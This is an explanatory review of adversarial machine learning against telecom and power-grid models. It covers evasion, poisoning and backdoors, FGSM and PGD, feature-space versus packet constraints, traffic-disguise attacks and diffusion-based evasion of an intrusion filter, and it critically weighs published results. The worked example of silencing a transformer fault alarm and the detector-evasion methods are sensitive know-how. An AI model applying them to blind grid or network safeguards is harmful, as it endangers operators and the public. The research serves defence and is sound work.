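# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in telecom and power networks, and the defences tested against them

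## Where do telecom and power networks use learned models, and how can inputs mislead them?

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate attempt to make a learned model give a wrong output. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Telecom and power operators use such models because their networks produce more measurements than staff could examine, and because some decisions have to come within a second. An attacker may alter the measurements a model reads, the data it learns from, or the model itself.

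Research on adversarial attacks began outside both industries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, traces it to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, when researchers got junk mail past simple classifiers by changing a few words. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues misled leading image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers began studying such attacks on power grids a few years later.

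### What the models read, and who acts on the result

A traffic classifier uses features such as packet sizes, timing and ports to label a flow (the packets that pass between two endpoints in one exchange) by protocol, application or type of service. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring, enforcing security and managing service quality among the uses of that label. An intrusion detector uses much the same features to label a flow "attack" or "benign". Software can block or slow a flow as soon as it receives the label, but an alert sent to a security analyst may wait minutes or hours. It is hard to tell from published work how far operators' live systems rely on learned classifiers rather than fixed rules.

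Anomaly detectors read telemetry, meaning the measurements, logs and alerts that equipment reports, and flag whatever departs from the usual pattern. In a 5G core network, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) can do this work. It collects data and supplies predictions to other parts of the core. Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*, built such a system on open-source 5G software with simulated phones and base stations. The part of the core that carries user traffic sent a report every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The system used these reports to build a graph of which addresses exchanged packets. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then classified whether a phone was behaving like a bot, based on its place in that graph. The function that manages connections received the results every second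 and disconnected any flagged phone without human involvement. Of the six earlier NWDAF systems in their comparison, only one acted on its own findings in this way, so the fully automatic loop is still mainly a research design.

Forecasting is the most established use of learned models in the power industry. A load forecaster predicts demand for each coming interval from past demand, weather and the calendar, and a solar or wind forecaster does the same for generation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), published by ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of the Texan load, describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT has in service. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other the consumption of large customers who can change their demand. Both update hourly and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead in hourly steps, and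 a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather, and staff see the result in a web tool for analysing market problems. In Britain, National Grid ESO worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on deep learning for solar forecasts, according to T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time*. The same article says other uses on the grid are still pilots or research.

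Fault diagnosis models take in voltages and currents from a power line, or alarms and logs from a telecom network, and output whether something has failed, what kind of failure it is and where it lies. A repair crew takes hours to act on that output, while a protection relay opens a breaker in a fraction of a second. Security assessment models predict whether the grid would stay stable after losing a line or a generator. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, cite a decision-tree toolbox that the iTesla project developed for the European transmission system and a similar method that researchers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. According to the same review, the French operator RTE aims to run its network autonomously with learned models. ERCOT has listed possible uses that still need a closer look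 before any work begins: tracing the source of oscillations, spotting telemetry that does not fit its source, and speeding up power-flow calculations.

The fastest decisions concern mobile cells. O-RAN is an open architecture for mobile radio networks in which software from several vendors works through standard interfaces. Its controller, the RIC, hosts applications that read performance measurements from cells and phones and send back instructions, such as how to divide radio capacity or when to hand a phone to another cell. Applications called xApps run on the near-real-time controller, which operates on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, according to Kirana and colleagues. Slower applications, called rApps, work on timescales above a second, typically minutes to hours. AT&T had an outside supplier's rApp running on its live network by July 2025, according to RCR Wireless News'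 *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). The evidence for xApps in commercial service is much weaker. In July 2026, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) still treated deploying and measuring AI inside an xApp as a research problem in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*. AI-RAN, a separate and loosely defined effort to build AI into radio networks, was also mostly at the trial stage in March 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026).

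These differences in speed strongly affect what an attack can do. Planners use a day-ahead load forecast for unit commitment, the decision on which generators will run tomorrow. They have hours to compare the forecast with yesterday's demand, a second forecast or their own experience, and the next day they can correct part of the damage by starting faster plants, at extra cost. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and the cell has already carried out most of them by the time an engineer looks at a graph. Even with time for review, a planner will accept a forecast that is wrong by a believable amount.

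### Attacks, and errors that nobody intended

Evasion misleads a trained model by altering its inputs during operation, without changing the model itself. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data or updates from which the model learns. Zhang and colleagues formulate poisoning as one optimisation nested inside another, in which the attacker looks for the bad training records that will do the most harm after the operator unknowingly trains on them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model can work normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

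Models also go wrong without an attacker. They make errors on correct inputs, and they become less reliable when conditions drift away from the training data, as when rooftop solar panels spread and midday demand falls below anything in the records. They can also receive bad data from a sensor that has stuck or lost its calibration. Bad data also affected ERCOT's real-time market, where ERCOT's analysis traced most price anomalies to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generators. Some problems could stay undetected for more than six months. ERCOT was using fixed rules to find these problems, and a partly learned replacement was still in development.

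An attack differs from all of these because somebody picks the false value for its effect on the model. Tekeste and colleagues likewise distinguish natural shifts in data from malicious worst-case changes. A test on held-out data shows how often the model errs on inputs that nobody chose, so it gives no bound on the error when an attacker chooses them. An operator who sees only one strange reading may be unable to tell whether it comes from an attack.

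### The attacker's problem

Write f for the trained model, x for the true input (a list of numbers), y for the right answer, and d for the change that the attacker adds. A loss function L measures how wrong an output is. In evasion the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make in an experiment. The bars stand for a measure of the change's size. This is usually the largest change to any single input, so ε = 0.1 lets every input move up or down by at most 0.1. Another measure counts how many inputs change, which suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors. An attack on a classifier succeeds if f(x + d) differs from y. Forecasts are almost never exactly right, so an attack on a forecasting model succeeds only if the error passes some threshold, such as the point where it changes which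 generators run.

Training a neural network and attacking it both use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter or input value changes. During training, the operator adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed data. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step:

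x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the corresponding input by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the budget limits each input separately, moving any of them by less has no benefit as long as the model is roughly linear over such a short distance.

A small linear model makes this concrete. Suppose an alarm for a power transformer reads three values, each scaled from 0 to 1: the temperature of the oil, the temperature outdoors, and the gas dissolved in the oil, which builds up when the insulation overheats. Hot oil is less suspicious on a hot day, so the outdoor temperature has a negative weight. With invented weights, the score is

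0.8 × oil − 0.5 × outdoors + 0.7 × gas − 0.28,

and the alarm sounds when the score is above zero. The transformer really is faulty, with readings of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0.48 − 0.10 + 0.07 − 0.28 = 0.17, and the alarm sounds. Now give the attacker a budget of 0.1 per reading. To lower the score, each reading must move against the sign of its weight.

| Reading | Weight | True value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
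|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature | +0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Outdoor temperature | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Dissolved gas | +0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.07 |

The three effects add up to −0.20, so the score falls to −0.03 and the alarm stays silent. All three changes are needed, because the two largest together would leave the score at 0.02 and the alarm would still sound. Each reading also has to change in the direction that lowers the score, which depends on the sign of its weight. An instrument fault that lowered all three readings by 0.1 would take only 0.10 off the score, which is too little to silence the alarm.

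In general, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. In a model with 300 inputs and weights of the same average size, changing each input by only 0.001 would produce the same shift of 0.20. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such small changes because they behave almost linearly.

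Real networks do curve, though, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack, therefore repeats the step with a smaller length α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))).

After each step, the attacker clips any input that has moved more than ε from its true value back to within that limit, then computes a new gradient and takes another step. Attackers often repeat this process from several random starting points. PGD would gain nothing over FGSM on the transformer alarm, because the gradient of a linear score points in the same direction everywhere. On a deep network, PGD usually finds worse errors than FGSM for the same ε, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a model is robust.

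### Attacks without the model's parameters

Both methods need the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute from full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but may send the model many inputs and observe the outputs, or may train an imitation of the target, called a surrogate, and use it to work out the input changes. When those changes also mislead the target, researchers call it transfer.

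The transformer alarm shows why transfer is plausible. If the attacker's surrogate has weights of 0.6, −0.7 and 0.9, all three are wrong but their signs are right. FGSM uses only the signs, so the attacker gets exactly the same altered readings. If the surrogate had the wrong sign for outdoor temperature, the score would drop by only 0.10 and the alarm would still sound. Deep models trained for the same task on similar data often respond in similar directions, but researchers have to measure how similar they are in each experiment.

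A universal perturbation is one precomputed alteration that misleads a model on many different inputs. Finding one for a linear score takes no extra work, because the same three changes lower the score by 0.20 whatever the readings are. They therefore suppress every true alarm with a score of up to 0.20. For a deep network, the attacker has to search for a single d that raises the average loss over a large sample of inputs, and it will normally do less harm on any one of them than a change tailored to that input. A universal perturbation is still useful against an xApp that reads new measurements several times a second, because the attacker can add it to every input without needing time to see each one and compute a new change, which they may not have.

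Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, applied these ideas to the power grid, and Zhang and colleagues credit them with raising the question first. Their attacker trains a surrogate model, computes its gradient and alters only the share of inputs with the largest gradients. They describe the step as following FGSM, but their formula uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the most sensitive inputs change most. The main target was a small neural network that classifies voltage signals as normal or as one of three kinds of disturbance. They generated 800 signals and kept 200 for testing, and the network classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly. With a noise level of 0.1 and changes to 40% of each signal, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which raised the number of errors from 5 to about 65. The paper's introduction gives a misclassification rate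 of over 70%, which this result does not support. A technician could still have recognised the disturbance in some of the altered signals that the network classified as normal. In a second test, on a simulated office building, the attack raised the error of a load forecast from 5.29% to 25.90% at the lowest noise level tried.

This early evidence is fairly convincing on the narrow point that power-system models share the weakness of image classifiers, but less convincing about how an attack would work in practice. The signals and the building were both simulated, and the surrogate learned from the same training data as the target, which is a generous assumption for an attacker who supposedly knows nothing about the model. The budget also limits only the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false value on the grid must also get past the operator's existing detectors, agree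 with the laws of physics and look harmless to a person. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could write to the inputs.

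## What can an attacker reach, and what limits a false input?

Few real attackers can write directly to a model's inputs. An intruder on a network chooses which packets to send, but the operator's software computes the features from them. Someone who takes over one electricity meter controls only that meter's readings. How an attacker gets in determines which inputs they can change, what they can learn about the model, and what resources the attempt requires.

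### Routes of access

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Inputs that can change | What the attacker can learn about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic the attacker sends anyway | Low: a phone or an infected computer is enough, though failed attempts may raise alerts | Size, number and timing of the attacker's own packets | Usually only whether the attack got through |
| Third-party data feed | Moderate to high: a break-in at the supplier, or equipment to imitate its signal | Whatever the feed carries, such as weather, prices or satellite time | Little, unless the operator publishes its forecasts or decisions |
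| Compromised meter or sensor | Moderate to high: access to each device, or a place on the network between devices | Readings from the devices or links reached | Little, unless alarms or switching reveal the output |
| Software inside the management platform | High: the software must pass the operator's checks, or the attacker must compromise an approved supplier | Shared measurements, if the software may write them | Possibly a great deal: the software may see both inputs and decisions, which is enough to train a surrogate |
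| Training data | Low if the operator trains on live traffic, high if staff check the data in an isolated environment | Records, and sometimes their labels, before training | Little until the retrained model is in use |

An attacker can easily send traffic but learns little from doing so. In *SoK*, a review of 98 publications on attacks against intrusion detectors, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) assume that the operator isolates the detector. An outsider then cannot see its scores, and only learns that an altered input worked if the whole attack succeeds. The attacker also cannot control some features, such as the round-trip time, which depends on the network and on the machine that answers.

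An attacker can sometimes falsify an outside feed without breaking into anything. Many devices on the grid get the time from navigation satellites. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), builds on laboratory tests in which other researchers sent counterfeit satellite signals to a commercial time server. A crude attack moved the server's clock by a few minutes in less than five minutes. A stealthier one moved it by about 1 microsecond an hour without noticeably changing the clock's reported status. The dissertation also considers how fake charging-station listings and false traffic reports could mislead a model that predicts drivers' routes. On synthetic data, changing a distance by 0.4 to 1.2 km could flip a prediction. Load forecasts also use outside weather data, although an operator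 can compare data from two suppliers.

An attacker may reach many readings at once from one position on a local network. In KIT's energy security laboratory, Sánchez Collado placed an attacking machine between an industrial controller and a model of a solar installation by impersonating the network switch that linked them. The machine intercepted all their messages and overwrote the data with zeros. The messages used Modbus, a common industrial protocol from 1979 that has no built-in authentication or encryption.

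Software inside the platform, such as an xApp, can observe more than any outsider, and its permissions determine whether it can also alter the data that other applications read.

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can reach training data. Vitorino and colleagues think an outsider usually cannot, because developers train detectors in secure environments on verified traffic, except when operators rely on third-party datasets or outsource their security. Sánchez Collado describes an attack on an operator that records its own live network for training. During the recording, the attacker replays genuine, harmless read commands to Siemens controllers, and the copies end up in the training set. The attacker also infers what the current detector flags by watching whether staff respond, for example by resetting the network, and uses these observations as labels to train a surrogate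 model. The scenario assumes that an insider has already revealed which features the detector uses.

### From feature space to problem space

Researchers call the numbers that a model reads the feature space, and the real packets or measurements behind them the problem space. Write z for the packets and φ for the software that computes features from them, so that x = φ(z). The attacker now wants to

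maximise L(f(φ(z′)), y), where z′ is traffic that the attacker can send and that still does its job.

FGSM and PGD produce a change d to the features x. The attacker must then find packets whose features equal x + d, and often none exist. Security researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The model's gradient is of limited help because φ, the function that maps packets to features, often has no inverse and no usable gradient of its own.

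Suppose a flow has 20 packets and 12,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes. The detector would classify it as benign if the mean were 500.

| Version of the flow | Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12,000 | 600 | Yes |
| Only the mean altered | 20 | 12,000 | 500 | No: 20 × 500 is 10,000 |
| Five packets of 100 bytes added | 25 | 12,500 | 500 | Yes |

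The attacker can lower the mean packet size to 500 bytes by sending five extra small packets, but this also raises the packet count by 25% and the byte count by about 4%. It may also change the flow's duration and the gaps between packets. If the detector treats a high packet count as suspicious, these side effects can cancel the benefit of the lower mean. Any two of packet count, byte count and mean packet size determine the third, but FGSM changes all three as if they were independent.

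Attacks can also put invalid values in fields that allow only a fixed set of values. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) reviews earlier attacks and describes how FGSM may add 0.1 to a field that can only be 0 or 1. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) notes that an attack may also change the protocol field to a value that does not exist.

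A record can obey every such rule and still be useless to the attacker. Vitorino and colleagues illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. It sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, because the server in their example closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. Suppose an attack method alters the shortest and longest gaps between packets. With gaps of 22 and 28 seconds, the attack still works. With gaps of 18 and 32 seconds, the traffic could exist, but the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives, so a detector that labels the flow "benign" is correct. A shortest gap of 26 seconds with a longest gap of 24 is impossible. The review uses "validity" to mean that a record follows the network's rules, and "coherence" to mean that it meets the needs of the particular attack.

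Measurements on a power grid are related by physical laws. Suppose one line brings 40 MW into a substation and two others carry away 25 MW and 15 MW. If an attacker lowers the 25 MW reading to 20 MW, 5 MW is unaccounted for, which is far more than a substation loses. Operators use a residual test to find such mismatches. An attacker who also controls the other outgoing reading can raise it to 20 MW and restore the balance. But meters at the far ends of both lines may still report the true flows, so the attacker may have to falsify those too.

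These attackers have more freedom in one respect than someone who alters a photograph. Nobody inspects a flow record by eye, so changes to it don't have to be small. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the number of features an attacker can alter rather than the size of each change.

### How many attacks survive the constraints

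Vitorino and colleagues list 26 attack methods that researchers had applied to intrusion detection, and judge that only five might be able to meet a network's constraints. One of the five is their own. Two others come from image research and would produce a realistic flow only occasionally, by chance.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much standard attacks weaken when invalid records are removed. They ran seven attacks, including FGSM and PGD, against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old public dataset of labelled connections. They altered only malicious records, then filtered out invalid results. For TCP traffic, the filter accepted a record only if it named one protocol, had yes/no fields of exactly 0 or 1, and combined a service and a status flag that can occur with TCP. Up to 80.3% of the altered records failed, depending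 on the attack. Removing these records reduced what they call the severity of the attacks by 52.49% to 99.84% in most cases.

The published filter does not check whether durations, byte counts and other continuous values are consistent with each other, so some of the surviving records may be impossible too. The paper also concludes that constraints often amplify an attack's impact, which is hard to reconcile with the falls it reports. The high share of invalid records still matters for defenders, who may spend money on the wrong weakness or train a model on inputs it will never receive.

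Five years earlier, Sheatsley and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result on the same dataset. Their algorithm alters one influential feature at a time and repairs the record as it goes. For example, if it changes the service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that cannot occur with TCP. It treats a value as possible with a protocol if the two appeared together at least once in the training set. Against one NSL-KDD model, the attack made at least 99% of the records of each attack type look benign while altering about four features on average. Its success rate exceeded 95% across the datasets tested.

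The two results are compatible because Grini and colleagues discarded the output of attacks that ignore the rules, while Sheatsley and colleagues built the rules into the search. Filtering shows how badly attacks designed for images fit network data, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who plans around the rules. Of their seven methods, Grini and colleagues rated the one that Sheatsley and colleagues had adapted as the most practical, because it alters few features.

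The 95% figure has a different weakness, because nobody checked whether the altered attacks would still work. The algorithm often changed the service to internet chat and raised a count of file accesses, because most records with those values in the dataset were benign. But changing an attack on a mail server into a chat session makes it a different attack. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to answer this objection by locking random sets of features to represent those an attack must preserve. The attack success rate began to drop when the attacker could alter only about 12 of the 41 features. With five alterable features, it was still just under 50%, even on the records that the model had classified with the most confidence. This result is useful, but the features that an attack depends on are not a random sample.

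Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, modelled the attacker's position more realistically. They kept every change within the value ranges and combinations recorded for that type of attack, and kept the shortest gap between packets below the longest. Their attacker saw only the predicted label and had up to 30 attempts per flow. On recordings of malware attacks on real connected devices, all four detectors started above 99% accuracy, and the worst affected fell to 68.35% on the attack flows. On a second dataset, from a testbed, one detector fell to 26.04%. Thirty answers per flow is more feedback than they expect an outsider to get. They also did not run the altered attacks, but inferred from past data that they would still work.

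Other researchers have tried more directly to ensure that an altered attack still works. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), experts chose which features could change without breaking the traffic, and the attacks evaded two kinds of classifier more than 90% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) describes attacks that alter the traffic itself, so the attacker doesn't need to work backwards from features to packets.

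*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) calls evasion highly challenging, mainly because existing studies rarely check that the altered packets still do harm. The objection is fair, and it applies to most of the success rates above. Those rates are good evidence that a model can go wrong on inputs that obey many of a network's rules, but poor evidence of how often a working intrusion would get through. The paper also considers packets easier for an attacker to reach than a model's feature vector, yet researchers have measured attacks through packets the least.

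Some recent papers acknowledge this limit. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) keeps packet and byte counts as whole numbers, allows no negative values, caps retransmitted bytes at the total and leaves categories such as the protocol unchanged, but it does not claim that an attacker could produce every altered flow. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treats changes to standardised features as evidence about the model, not about real traffic.

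### Do explanations for operators also help attackers?

Operators may want to know why a model raised an alarm, and the EU's AI Act adds pressure for transparency in critical infrastructure. Explanation methods such as SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to an output. An attacker could use the same estimates to choose which inputs to alter. Sánchez Collado tested this on several models from the power industry.

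The first test used two classifiers that detect attacks in Modbus traffic from six features. The address and the message length were the most important features for both. Altering those two cut the detection of denial-of-service messages from 94.8% to 0% with one classifier and to 1% with the other. Detection of messages with falsified data fell from 88.9% to 0% with the first classifier but rose to 100% with the second. Making the same change to every other possible pair of features harmed detection less.

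The ranking was therefore right, but it saved the attacker little work, since six features form only 15 pairs. On a model with 640 inputs, which form 204,480 pairs, it could save much more. The attack also relied on full knowledge of the model and edited feature vectors, not packets. It changed some addresses by up to 59.3% of their range, and a Modbus command with a different address may no longer reach its intended target.

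Sánchez Collado ran three poisoning tests to compare features chosen by explanation methods with features chosen at random. Each test involved adding noise to the chosen features in the training data, retraining the model and counting how many disturbances or attacks it then labelled normal. The last column gives the range across the individual explanation methods.

| Model | No poisoning | Random features | Features chosen by one explanation method |
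|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of power disturbances | 26 | 1,063 | 141 to 1,056 |
| Detector reading streamed currents and voltages | 81 | 97 | 182 to 197 |
| Detector reading substation control messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanations clearly helped the attacker against the detector that reads currents and voltages, and the detector's overall accuracy stayed near 99%, which gave little warning of the attack. Against the disturbance classifier, random noise hid as many disturbances as the best explanation method did, and the results varied widely between runs. Random noise lowered that classifier's overall accuracy to 69.45%, while two of the three explanation methods lowered it further, to 47.82% and 38.88%. The third lowered it less than random noise did.

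The attack that replays Siemens commands is more realistic, because every packet it adds is genuine. The attacker used explanations of a surrogate model to rank features, then replayed one influential kind of packet. A 4% increase in that feature cut the detector's accuracy from 98.86% to 68.44%. A detector that labelled everything an attack would have scored about 62% on the same data. There was no comparison with replaying a randomly chosen packet, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

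The dissertation concludes that explanations consistently make attacks easier and stronger, but these mixed results do not support so strong a conclusion. They also do not show whether the explanations on an operator's screen help attackers. In the Modbus and Siemens tests, the attacker computed the explanations from the model or a surrogate, so hiding the operator's display would not have affected the attack. A leaked explanation would be most useful to an attacker who cannot observe the model often enough to build a good surrogate.

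## Can traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors be evaded?

Researchers have evaded all the main kinds of traffic model, at least on recorded data. The attacks succeed far less often when the attacker has to alter real packets while sending them, without knowing the rest of the flow.

### What an endpoint can change

A phone, computer or server at one end of a flow can add bytes to its packets (padding), send packets with no useful content (dummy packets), or delay packets. It usually can't shrink a packet without losing data, or send one before the data exists. Which of these changes helps evade a model depends on the model's inputs.

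| Model | What it reads | Useful changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte classifier | The content of one packet or of the first few, sometimes with port numbers | Padding, a dummy packet, different ports | Bandwidth: padding enlarges every packet, while one dummy packet may be enough for a whole flow. Changing ports adds no bytes |
| Flow classifier | Sizes, directions and timing of packets, or statistics computed from them | Padding, dummy packets, delay | Bandwidth for padding and dummy packets, speed for delay |
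| Anomaly detector | Often the same features, compared with a learned picture of normal traffic | Delay, and packet sizes and gaps that resemble normal traffic | Mostly speed |

The receiving end must also remove any padding and dummy packets. A user disguising a video call can run a proxy at each end of the connection to do this. An intruder attacking a server has no proxy there, and the server may treat the extra bytes as part of the request. Delaying packets suits intruders better because it doesn't require the receiver's cooperation.

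### Changes worked out in advance

FGSM and PGD compute a change for a complete input, but the sender of a live flow doesn't have one. In an internet call, the next packets depend on what the caller says next, and the other party produces half of the flow. In *Adversarial Network Traffic*, Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020) therefore used universal perturbations. From recorded examples of each type of traffic, such as calls, they computed one block of bytes, or one set of packet sizes or gaps, which the sender adds to every new flow of that type.

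Sadeghzadeh and colleagues designed three attacks for classifiers that sort traffic into chat, email, file transfer, streaming, torrent and calls. AdvPad inserts adversarial bytes at the start or end of every packet's payload. AdvPay puts them in one dummy packet, sent just after the client's first packet. AdvBurst adds several dummy packets to the end of a burst, which is a run of packets in one direction. These packets can contain anything, because only their sizes or timing matter. The researchers consider AdvBurst the hardest of the three to detect.

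The table shows recall, the share of each type of traffic that the classifier labels correctly, when the attacker has full knowledge of it. The last column shows the results of the same changes on a second network with a different design.

| What the classifier reads | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Recall under attack | Accuracy of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One packet, with ports | AdvPad at the start | 88.09% | Under 25% for every type, with 10% more bandwidth | 82.01% to 42.82%, with 20% more bandwidth |
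| One packet, payload only | AdvPad at the start | 66.71% | Under 3% for every type, with 30% more bandwidth | 63.22% to 8.42%, with 20% more bandwidth |
| First ten packets, with ports | AdvPay | 81.52% | Under 3.52% for every type, with 500 bytes | 77.40% to 42.91%, with 750 bytes |
| Sizes of the first 100 packets | AdvBurst | 76.21% | Under 11.65% for chat, email and torrent, with five packets | 67.94% to 30.76%, with seven packets |
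| Gaps between the first 100 packets | AdvBurst | 76.51% | Under 16.4% for chat, torrent and calls, with seven packets | 69.62% to 31.31%, with seven packets |

Padding at the start of a payload harmed classification far more than padding at the end, probably because most protocols begin with a fixed structure and end with arbitrary data. More padding did not always help the attacker. Streaming flows contain long bursts from the server, so with more than seven dummy packets, the classifier that uses gaps began to classify them correctly again.

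Random changes also greatly reduced the classifiers' performance. Against the classifier that uses packet sizes, dummy packets of random size worked very well for chat, email and torrent traffic. Against the classifier that uses the gaps between packets, computed changes were only slightly better than random ones for most types of traffic. The classifiers were therefore fragile in general, and the attacker's optimisation explains only part of the drop in performance.

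### Disguising a flow packet by packet

Operators with fast links can't store every flow until it ends, so some classifiers decide from the first few packets. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether a sender can deceive such a classifier about encrypted traffic. The sender wants to get around censorship, so they have to make the classifier mistake a blocked application for a specific allowed one. A customer who wanted a download to get the same priority as a phone call would face the same task.

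The system can only pad and delay packets. By default, it can add up to 30% more bytes and lengthen the early part of the flow by up to 50%. A proxy at the user's end and a relay beyond the classifier each alter the packets they send. The attacker trains the system on surrogate classifiers and never queries the real one.

The success rate depends heavily on whether the system can see later packets before it alters earlier ones. When the system could examine all of the first 30 packets before altering any, the classifier gave the desired label to 82.0% of flows in a VPN traffic dataset and 81.8% in a mobile traffic dataset. When the system had to commit to each packet before the next one appeared, those rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Random guessing would give the desired label about 20% of the time on the VPN dataset, which has five classes, and about 8% on the mobile dataset, which has twelve.

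Wu and colleagues point out that the higher figures are an upper bound. To reach them in practice, the sender would have to hold back the first packet until the thirtieth was ready, which is impossible if the other side is waiting for a reply. They also tried a universal perturbation under the packet-by-packet rules, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to only 15.48% of VPN flows and 4.11% of mobile flows. This is far weaker than the 2020 results suggest, but in 2020 any wrong label counted as a success and the attacker could add dummy packets.

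Disguising VPN traffic packet by packet increased bandwidth use by only 3.02%, compared with 19.80% for the universal perturbation. Wu and colleagues also turned the altered flows back into packets and replayed them in an emulated network, which lost no packets until the padded traffic exceeded the capacity of the narrowest link. Replaying packets gives better evidence than altering a table of features, although it is still not a test on an operator's network. After four rounds of retraining both the attack and the defence, the attack's success rate with all 30 packets known had fallen to 43.5%.

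Some detectors fail under much cruder changes. Intruders often hide their origin by passing through a chain of compromised computers, and a detector can look for matching flows into and out of each one. In *Tracing the Chain* (2026), the sender significantly weakened two learned detectors of this kind by combining bursts of dummy packets with random delays, without using gradients or a surrogate model. In the lightest setting, each packet had a 25% chance of being delayed by up to one second.

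### Flow records that resemble ordinary traffic

An operator can put a filter in front of an intrusion detector to discard inputs that look altered. FGSM and PGD attacks often produce unusual records, which are easier to filter out. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) tried to get past both the filter and the detector with records that resemble ordinary traffic.

The attack first chooses which features to alter. It computes the correlation r between every pair of features, converts r to a distance of √(2(1 − r)), and groups features that are close together. The attack may alter only features outside these groups: 16 of 39 in the UNSW-NB15 dataset, 30 of 77 in CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019.

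This method is a weak way to enforce a network's rules. The attack is allowed to alter the shortest packet length, although doing so can also change the mean. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the link but consider it weak enough to ignore. The formula also gives the greatest possible distance to two features that always move in opposite directions, so it can treat closely linked features as independent.

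The second stage uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. The attack adds noise to a real flow record, and the model then removes the noise. After each removal step, the attack checks whether the detector misclassifies the record. If it doesn't, the attack alters the chosen features with FGSM, PGD or a related gradient method. The next removal step pulls the record back towards the patterns in the training data.

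The gradient method changes only the chosen features, but adding and removing noise recalculates the whole record. This procedure does not guarantee that totals and averages still agree, or that an altered attack record still describes a working attack. Kumar and colleagues compared the overall distributions of real and altered records and inspected some by hand. They altered only flow records and report no test with real packets.

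The attacks targeted four neural networks on each dataset, using full knowledge of each network. The table gives three examples, each with the plain gradient method for comparison. The filter is MANDA, which looks for records that lie near the detector's decision boundary or whose label differs from that of similar records.

| Dataset and detector | Attack | Accuracy before attack | After attack, no filter | After attack, with filter |
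|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | FGSM | 89.12% | 16.43% | 62.23% |
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | Diffusion with FGSM | 89.12% | 65.71% | 46.84% |
| CICIDS2017, one hidden layer | PGD | 95.30% | 5.59% | 70.14% |
| CICIDS2017, one hidden layer | Diffusion with PGD | 95.30% | 71.98% | 69.85% |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | FGSM | 99.82% | 66.04% | 94.25% |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | Diffusion with FGSM | 99.82% | 97.39% | 64.37% |

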